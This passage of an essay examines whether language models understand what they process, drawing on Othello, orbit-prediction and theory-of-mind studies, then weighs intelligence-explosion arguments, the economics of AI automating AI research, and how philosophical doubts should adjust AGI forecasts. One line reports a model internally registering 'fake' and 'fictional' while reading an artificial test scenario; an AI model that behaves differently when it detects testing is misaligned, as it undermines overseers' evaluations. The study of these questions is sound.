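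Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that this quick argument for reference fails because a word's history does not generally explain why it refers to what it does. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also reject the argument, from the rival internalist position.

Whether a language model's words refer to anything has little effect on what the model can do. Luke refers to Peano but would fail an exam about him. If the ants traced a correct bread recipe by chance, a baker could use it to make good bread even if the marks referred to nothing.

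### Two things people mean by "understand"

"Understanding" can mean an experience, such as suddenly seeing the point of a joke. It can also mean having an internal model, which is a set of states inside a system that correspond to parts of a subject and that the system can use to work out things nobody has told it. For example, if one person memorises the turns from the station to the library and another learns the layout of the town, both can usually get there, but only the second can easily find another way when a bridge is closed.

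Seeing how a system responds to a closed bridge tests whether it has an internal model, but not whether it has experiences. Lin (2026) similarly distinguishes functional from human-like understanding in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A system without an internal model will probably fail when circumstances change in ways its rules do not cover, so having such a model is the kind of understanding that matters to a claim about performance.

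People who think language models don't understand what they process often call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021. Lin explains that the phrase was shorthand for a broad criticism of very large models. That criticism included the claim that models put words together without reference to meaning, as well as concerns about where their data came from and the harm that humanlike text could do.

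The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, objects that such descriptions confuse what a network is trained to do with how it does it. If the best way to predict text is to model what the text is about, training may produce such a model, but it may instead produce a simpler set of rules that predicts almost as well. As long as those rules predict well, nothing in training forces the network to replace them. Researchers therefore have to examine trained networks to find out which they have learned.

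### Othello

The first well-known evidence of an internal model came from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the numbers inside the network, and the probe mostly succeeded. When they changed the numbers that represented the board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

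The changed moves are important evidence because a probe alone can find information that the network never uses. A probe's results also depend on how experimenters describe the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results when they switched from a fixed description to one that depended on whose turn it was.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained Othello networks new tasks that depended on the board and examined how the networks generalised from a few examples. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they have reached the same position, even if the moves came in a different order. The networks often did not, although about 90% of their preferred moves were legal.

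When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks further to reproduce the whole board, the networks' versions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Apparently the networks had kept track of enough to choose a legal move, which is what their training had rewarded. Both sides can find support in Othello, because a network can have an internal board that affects its moves but is too incomplete to help much with anything else.

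### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a network that could predict planets' orbits had also learned the force that explains them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains many other phenomena.

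They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million connection strengths to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not met before, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, using 1% of the correct forces in our own solar system as examples. By Newton's law,

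force = G × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. A system that already used this law internally should have needed very few examples, but the network's forces were poor.

The experimenters also trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. In five samples they got five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison system that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

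This is strong evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without an internal model of the causes, but weaker evidence about what networks can learn. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure largely to the way the data had been presented by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any other two, so the network had to learn from the data which places are close together. It learned this only roughly. Points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds inside the network, and without accurate distances it could not have applied Newton's law. In small experiments by Liu and colleagues, doubling the number of intervals increased the data needed to learn an equally good map by a factor of about 2.2.

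They made three changes. They gave the network ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how much of the past it could use. The last change works because of how Newton's laws apply over short steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that could use a long record of a planet's positions learned to fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve, much as Kepler would have done. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the forces. The last two positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. For example, if a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12 in one unit of time, it will reach 14 after another unit if nothing pulls on it, or 13 if a force produces an acceleration of −1.

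Liu and colleagues already knew the law they hoped to find, so their success does not show that a network would find an unknown one. But their changes were quite general. They built in the assumptions that nearby places are similar and that the recent past is enough to predict what happens next, but nothing about gravity. The 2025 result therefore reflects that network and its training more than a lasting limit on machines.

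### Transparent bags

Language models have also relied on shallow rules. Bender and Koller describe experiments from 2019 with BERT, an early language model from Google. In one, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it relied heavily on the words they shared. Such a rule would wrongly accept that "The dog ran away" follows from "The cat chased by the dog ran away". On questions designed to defeat such rules, BERT did significantly worse than chance.

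Later experiments are harder to interpret. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can track what other people think. For example, a girl puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where the girl will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, matched people on published false-belief tasks, but many of these were probably in its training data. On one set of newly written tests of the same general ability, it scored about ten percentage points below people. On forty new false-belief tasks, it did about as well as six-year-olds.

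The psychologist Tomer Ullman made simple changes to the tasks. In one original task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an older model, still answered as if the person would believe the label. The model seems to have followed a rule that a wrong label means a false belief.

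In 2025, Pi and colleagues found another explanation for many of the mistakes, which disappeared when they spelled out what the change implied, for instance that anyone can see inside a transparent bag. Once the models had the relevant fact, they could often work out what the person believed. Keller and Eisenmann connect the missing fact with learning only from language, since such a model has never seen a transparent bag. That gives some support to Harnad's view that grounding matters, although in these cases a sentence of text was enough, without visual input.

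### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, became one of the best-known criticisms of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The experimenters compared these models with similar ones that answered more directly, using puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

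The direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. The accuracy of both fell to zero on hard puzzles, and the experimenters concluded that reasoning models eventually reach the same fundamental limits as direct models.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that paper's conclusions. Its human author thanks the language model Claude Opus for most of the writing, but readers can check the objections themselves. Some of the puzzles had no solution. Models can also write only a limited amount, so an answer that exceeds the limit counts as wrong even if the model knows the method. A long solution is also not necessarily difficult to work out.

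In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one wrong move makes the answer wrong. A system that knows the method but errs on one move in 1,000 is therefore more likely to fail as the number of disks grows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Less than 1 in 100 trillion |

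The model's accuracy would collapse even though its grasp of the puzzle stayed the same. Most people who know the method could not write out 32,767 moves without a mistake either. None of this proves that the models had the method. To find out, experimenters could ask for the next move from many different positions, or for a short program that prints the solution. Failure on those tests would be much better evidence that the models were following shallow rules.

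Reliability still matters for practical work, whatever the explanation. A system that makes an error every thousand steps cannot finish a 30,000-step job unless it checks and corrects its work.

### A workspace inside the model

Researchers have also looked for reasoning inside large language models. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported an internal "J-space" in Claude models. According to Sekatskaya, they found that separate parts of the network handle routine work such as grammar, while multi-step problems pass through a shared set of internal states. They could identify abstract concepts in these states before the model had written anything, such as "fake" and "fictional" when it was reading an artificial test scenario.

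Sekatskaya also reports that the contents of the workspace affect what the language model writes next. If so, this is better evidence of an internal model than a successful probe alone, because the language model is using the information. She compares the result with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its parts at once. She leaves open whether J-space meets the theory's conditions for experience, and whether the theory is true.

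The evidence she describes does not decisively establish, as she thinks it does, that processes like human deliberation determine the models' text. A shared workspace shows that a model brings information together, but not that its conclusions are sound. One of the nonsensical laws of gravity could pass through a workspace as easily as Newton's. Other laboratories would also have to find something similar in other companies' models before anyone could call it a general feature of language models.

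Analyses of networks' internal workings also show evidence of shallower methods. Vafa and colleagues cite two from 2024, one of a network trained on Othello and one of models doing arithmetic, which found collections of separate rules of thumb rather than a single coherent method. Keller and Eisenmann, however, report circuits in language models that carry out symbolic reasoning in several steps. These findings don't contradict each other, because a network trained on many subjects can be as uneven as a person who understands fractions but does long division by a half-remembered trick.

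### Which failures have lasted

The best evidence for internal models comes from experiments in which researchers changed an internal state and the answer changed, as with Othello, or traced the steps of the reasoning. The clearest cases of shallow rules are BERT, which relied on shared words, and the orbit network, whose law of gravity changed from case to case. A single verdict is unlikely to hold for every subject or every model.

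Several of the failures did not last. Newer models soon reached near-perfect scores on the harder language tests that followed BERT. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent forces by making three fairly simple changes. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its trouble with transparent bags is a reason to repeat the test on current systems but doesn't show that they would fail it. The models tested in *The Illusion of Thinking* are also out of date. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that later systems can reason correctly through long problems, though writing a proof is a different task from writing out thousands of moves. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against the idea that language models can only apply rules they have practised.

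Testing these systems remains a problem. The orbit network would have passed any test that asked only for the planets' next positions, so experimenters have to ask different questions to find out what a system has learned.

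## From human-level to superhuman intelligence

Many people expect superintelligence to follow if engineers build AGI, although AGI does not guarantee it. The idea goes back at least to Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they could think (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The simplest argument for this is that human ability is not a natural limit. A more ambitious argument is that capable machines would design better machines, which would design better ones still.

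### No ceiling at the human level

Good (1962) thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with that of a human baby to cost many times more, but thought a small further increase would be enough for "the baby Newton and better". The gap between an ordinary person and Newton looks enormous to people but may be very small in engineering terms.

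Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with Dennett, he estimates that about a hundred billion humans have ever lived and thinks that all their minds fill only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. But the size of that space doesn't show that it contains better minds or that engineers could build them. The practical advantages of machines are easier to assess.

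Running a human-level program on hardware ten times as fast yields ten years of thinking in one year. A program can also keep an exact copy of everything it has read. Each new surgeon needs many years of training, whereas developers can copy a trained program as often as their hardware allows. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would have to work about 158 million times as fast as all those scientists together. He thinks it would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its methods of thinking were close to the best possible.

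These advantages have limits. A faster thinker still has to wait for cells to grow in a dish, and a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake. People already do some tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses. But machines have surpassed people at chess and Go, and a machine that equalled people at almost everything would probably overtake them at many tasks as soon as someone gave it more hardware. This supports the claim that machines would exceed us, but not that they would do so quickly or by a huge margin.

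### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument for a huge margin comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

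Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected it by 2000.

His third step compares the machine with people, but an explosion requires the machine to design something better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step for one generation. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine they can design, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. This does not yet guarantee that the improvement will be large, or that the next machine will make an equally large improvement.

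A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks parodied Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. We may be unable to train a superteacher at all, and a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

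### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to choose which premise to reject. It goes from AI with average human intelligence to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and then to AI++, which is far more intelligent than any person.

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
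4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Soon after" means within decades, not the centuries of "before long". The equivalence premise rests mainly on the emulation argument.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Whole-brain emulation isn't either, because a more accurate emulation of an ordinary person would still be only as intelligent as that person, though its makers could run it faster or alter it. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Chalmers thinks that AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one.

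The amplification premise needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he compares Turing, who invented the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. He thinks a fairly small difference in design ability produced this large difference in results.

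All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, governments may ban it, or the first AI+ systems may be disinclined to build successors. (As with Searle's objection to Bostrom, "disinclined" need only describe what the machines do.) Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle. When he raised a possible ban at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not impose one, for fear that another country would build AI+ first.

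The exception for defeaters makes the conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If computing power runs short, a defender can call this a defeater, while a critic can reply that people never had the ability. Chalmers admits that the distinction between a defeater and a lack of ability is not sharp.

### When each gain is smaller than the last

Whether there is an explosion depends largely on how each generation's gain compares with the one before. Suppose that the first machine to design a successor improves on itself by *g* points, and that each later gain is *r* times the previous one. The total gain is

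*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + *gr*³ + …

If *r* is below 1, the total never exceeds *g* ÷ (1 − *r*), however many generations there are. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In the table, *g* is 10 points on a scale where the best human scores 100.

| Ratio *r* | Total gain after 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
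| 1 | 50 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | 11,639 | None |

Machines could far surpass human intelligence even if each gain is smaller than the last. If each gain is 0.99 times the previous one, the limit is 1,000 points, ten times the score of the best human. A critic who expects diminishing returns therefore has to say how quickly the gains will shrink.

The same sum applies to time. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined machines that double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the machines now work twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, as Chalmers notes, but many generations of machines could fit into a short time before the process reached a physical limit.

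Drew McDermott replied to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. The arithmetic is right, but Chalmers answers that his argument already required every gain to be at least as large as some fixed amount, so McDermott has to show that real gains will shrink. McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. McDermott (2012) goes further and claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a tractable number of steps, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

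Chalmers replies that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which takes a small improvement. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods after that, so no single method has to work forever. A difference between P and NP would also not rule out very large improvements. It would mean that no fast method always finds the shortest route through many cities, but programs still find much better routes than people do.

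### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives better reasons to expect shrinking gains. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies enormously increased their research effort as each unit of it became about 18 times less productive.

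Thorstad thinks that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the researchers. He also objects to the example of Turing, which describes one moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

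Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a similar argument. He calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to it by the difficulty of improving it. To show how the difficulty might fall, he supposes that machines have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort behind better hardware was not constant, so the historical record suggests that improvement has become harder.

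Thorstad's other evidence is that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and two other fields. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are constructed so that every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers noted in 2010 that any measure on which his argument succeeds can almost certainly be rescaled so that it fails. A machine that doubles its score every generation makes growing gains on an ordinary scale but constant ones on a logarithmic scale. The ratio *r* therefore means little until someone chooses a scale that tracks what people care about, such as diseases cured.

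Fast growth can also stop. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. But he denies only that accelerating growth will continue until machines are many times more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect machines to outperform the best scientists.

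Falling productivity also doesn't determine how fast a field will advance, since effort may rise faster than productivity falls, as it did for computer chips. If machines do the research, more capable machines and more copies of them would add to the effort. Economists have tried to find out whether they would add enough to offset falling productivity.

### An explosion without a single intelligence

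The argument so far treats intelligence as one quantity that a designer can raise, but many people reject the idea that intelligence has a single scale. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* reports Ned Block's suggestion that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks", and that a bag of tricks won't produce an intelligence explosion. Improving one trick might not improve the others.

In a related objection, Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that people would also do badly in a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past, but we don't live in one. The theorem does not prevent one system from being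 better than another at nearly everything that matters in our universe.

Chalmers answers the objection by dropping the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability that amplifies itself. Programming is one example, if better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. Programming ability would then explode, and so would any other ability that rises with it. This version is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open which abilities would rise. Better programming might bring better physics but not more skill at negotiating a peace treaty. Chalmers suggests that an excellent designer could build a separate system for negotiation, but that would work only if the designer could tell good negotiation from bad.

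The claims in the argument differ in kind, so different things would count against them.

| Claim | Philosophical or empirical? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can match human performance | Both | A sound argument that machines must fail at some task, or a lasting record of failure |
| People can compare intelligence, or some substitute, between systems | Mainly philosophical | Reasonable scales that rank the same systems in opposite orders |
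| Human-level AI will come from an extendible method | Empirical | A method that stalls at the human level despite better algorithms and more training |
| Better systems are proportionately better designers | Empirical | Gains that shrink from one generation to the next |
| Other abilities rise with design ability | Empirical, once someone names the abilities | Rapid progress in programming with little progress elsewhere |
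| No defeater intervenes | Empirical | Bans, disasters or shortages |

Most philosophical positions on machine minds concern only the first of these claims. Searle could accept every row, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

### AI research by AI

By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the work of AI research, so economists could begin to estimate how strongly advances in AI speed up further advances. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is weaker than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

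In the central feedback loop proposed for AI progress, better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of computing, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

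Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of the algorithms raises an AI system's index by about 7 points. To keep the process going, those 7 points have to make research about three times as productive, which is roughly 15% per point if the gains compound continuously. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points make research only about 1.9 times as productive.

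In terms of the series above, the ratio is about 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, so an initial gain of 10 would grow to a total of about 25 and then stop. AI would speed up its own development, but progress would still depend on people adding researchers and computers. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

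The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks. It is calculated by assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency, and using these in the same formula changes the threshold substantially.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
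|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | About 18% | No |
| 3 times | About 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | About 13% | No |
| 10 times | About 7% | Yes |

The highest estimate would reverse the conclusion. The model could also be wrong in the other direction. If total research effort is growing faster than it assumes, each unit of effort is producing less, and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

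The 9% is also uncertain because it rests largely on what people say about their own work. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a finding by Favaro and Clark that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, especially if the code is longer or needs more correction. An experiment that gave some research teams a stronger model than others and compared the results would provide a better measure.

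#### Where the loop could stall

Even a strong feedback loop may run into a bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which takes half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing from 100 units to 55. If the step needed no computing at all, the total would still be 50, so the whole process cannot become more than twice as efficient unless someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that begin quickly and then fade.

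The computing needed for experiments is one likely bottleneck. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If new ideas are of little use until someone tests them on thousands of chips, a million artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Economists have tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace extra computing, but their results are inconclusive.

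Tests of research skill give mixed results. Recent models generally beat human experts given 8 to 40 hours on problems with a clear score to improve, but the developers' reports on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 describe low success rates on complex debugging. If AI mainly helps where it can check its answers easily, algorithms could improve rapidly while abilities such as managing people or judging a legal dispute improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would be Chalmers's programming explosion without similar gains in other abilities, and would not amount to superintelligence.

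Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. This can relieve a shortage of computing power even if algorithms improve slowly. But AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors rather than customers, and the wider economy has been slow to respond. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

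## What a philosophical position should do to a forecast

People who forecast how fast AI will improve usually assume that nothing inherent in machines will prevent this. A reader who thinks one of the sceptical philosophers may be right has to work out whether to adjust the forecast, and by how much.

### From a belief to a number

The figures in this example are only an illustration. Anna and Ben both start with a 60% chance that AGI will exist by 2050 if no barrier prevents it. Anna thinks it 50% likely that Searle is right and that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle grants the performance, so the chance of AGI is the same whether he is right or wrong:

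0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

Ben has no opinion about Searle, but he gives a 20% chance to a real barrier to performance. He might suspect, for example, that Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine will cope with open-ended life. If there is such a barrier, AGI will not arrive by 2050 or at any other time:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

Ben therefore multiplies his forecast by 0.8, whatever figure he starts with. Anna is much more confident in her philosopher than Ben is in his, but her forecast does not change.

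If Ben took his 60% from a survey of experts, some of them will already have allowed for a barrier, so he would be counting it twice. The barrier also has to rule out AGI entirely. If it only slowed progress, so that the chance of AGI by 2050 fell to 30%, his answer would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. And it has to affect enough tasks, which the barrier in Lucas's argument would not.

Combining several possible barriers is harder. Suppose Ben also gives 20% to Dreyfus's view that common sense depends on a human body and way of life. If the two views were independent, he would multiply by 0.8 twice and get 0.64. But they overlap a good deal, because both concern situations that nobody can describe in advance. If they were right or wrong together, the correct figure would still be 0.8. Taking off another 20% for every sceptical argument would make the forecast far too low.

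### Testable claims in philosophical arguments

Ben's 20% needs a basis, and one could be the record of earlier predictions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | A machine will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
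| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a brain and simulating it |
| Issue or general statement about the field | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of knowledge |

Arguments that AI is impossible belong in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues also classify predictions by method, such as causal models, extrapolated trends, philosophical arguments or expert judgement. Another method is the outside view, which means predicting that a case will turn out as similar past cases did.

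When a philosophical argument does not seem to predict anything, Armstrong and colleagues look for a testable claim in the intuitions behind it. Lucas's argument puts no clear limit on what a machine can do, but they take from it the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Whether such a prediction comes true does not settle whether the original argument is correct. If advanced systems had no trouble with self-reference, Lucas could still say that each of them has a Gödel sentence.

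They do the same with Searle. They accept that the Chinese room puts no limit on performance, and they find three predictions in the material around it:

1. Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding are mistaken, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than one that uses ordinary programs.

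In 2014 they considered the first two correct, because researchers had moved away from programs made of explicit rules, and thought it too early to judge the third. That shift supports the prediction that such programs would not succeed. It is much weaker support for the idea that philosophy helps designers, since engineers may have changed course simply because the old programs did not work.

The prediction about brain-like parts depends on the assumption that understanding is hard to fake, which Searle did not make. Since 2014, language models on ordinary digital chips have passed a Turing test. This is some evidence against the prediction, but not strong evidence, because nobody has put comparable money and effort into machines built from brain-like parts. If Anna accepted the assumption, she might still lower her forecast slightly, but because of the assumption rather than the Chinese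 room.

### The outsider and the experts

Armstrong and colleagues think much more highly of Dreyfus as a forecaster. In 1965 he expected the optimism of AI researchers to fade, and it did. He also gave good reasons, including the ambiguity of ordinary language and the importance of context. They consider this impressive for an outsider with no technical background. But they think he took his conclusions too far when he suggested that digital computers were already close to their limit.

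Armstrong and colleagues contrast Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The four organisers were leading experts, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They wrote in their proposal that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider the proposal careful and well thought out, but its predictions very wrong. At the time, people would have had good reason to trust the experts over Dreyfus.

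Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should be less certain. The computer scientists of 1965 did not have to believe Dreyfus, but they should have given him some chance of being right. Ben's 20% follows this advice. The study does not support a general rule of trusting outsiders, because the five predictions it examines in detail are all famous, and nobody remembers most of the outsiders who were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also say that such predictions usually fail.

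### Ten years from 1957

Dreyfus was answering a forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. They made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech that Simon gave in 1957 and the two published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | Thirty years late: Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, though it never held the title |
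| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Not within ten years, but AI systems had done so by 2026 at the latest |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, because the speech does not specify which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Hard to score, because many theories could count as such statements |

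Simon based these predictions on a few programs. One found proofs in logic, one learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a judge had told him was interesting. He warned his audience that there were still very few examples, but he expected that within a "visible future", which he did not date, machines would be able to handle the whole range of problems that people can.

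The missed deadlines are strong evidence against inferring from a few early successes that a goal will be reached in ten years. They are hardly any evidence against functionalism, which doesn't imply a date. They are also no evidence that machines could not do these things, since machines later did at least two of them.

Simon also said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that it was irresponsible to use such words about machines without explaining them carefully, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's book chapter on Simon. Simon and Newell stood by what they had said. Bellman's complaint was justified, because a listener could easily have taken the speech as a claim about minds. But the chess prediction was clear enough for anyone to check, whatever Simon meant by "think".

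Forty-one years after the speech, Rapaport asked Simon by email where he had published the chess prediction. In his reply, which is online as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not say how he judged their success. The chess prediction succeeded if a forecast only has to come true eventually, but that standard ignores its ten-year deadline.

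Armstrong and colleagues found a similar gap between a forecaster's own score and other people's. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements from them, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", which is respectable for predictions that were often quite specific. A review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct.

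### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) checked on Simon's chess prediction two years before it was due and wrote that no existing chess program could play even amateur chess. He supported this with the example of a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, which had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

He came close to implying that a computer would never beat the world chess champion, though he did not write it. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and put chess in one where he thought digital computers could achieve only a little. He wrote that significant progress there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and that the human brain was the only existing example.

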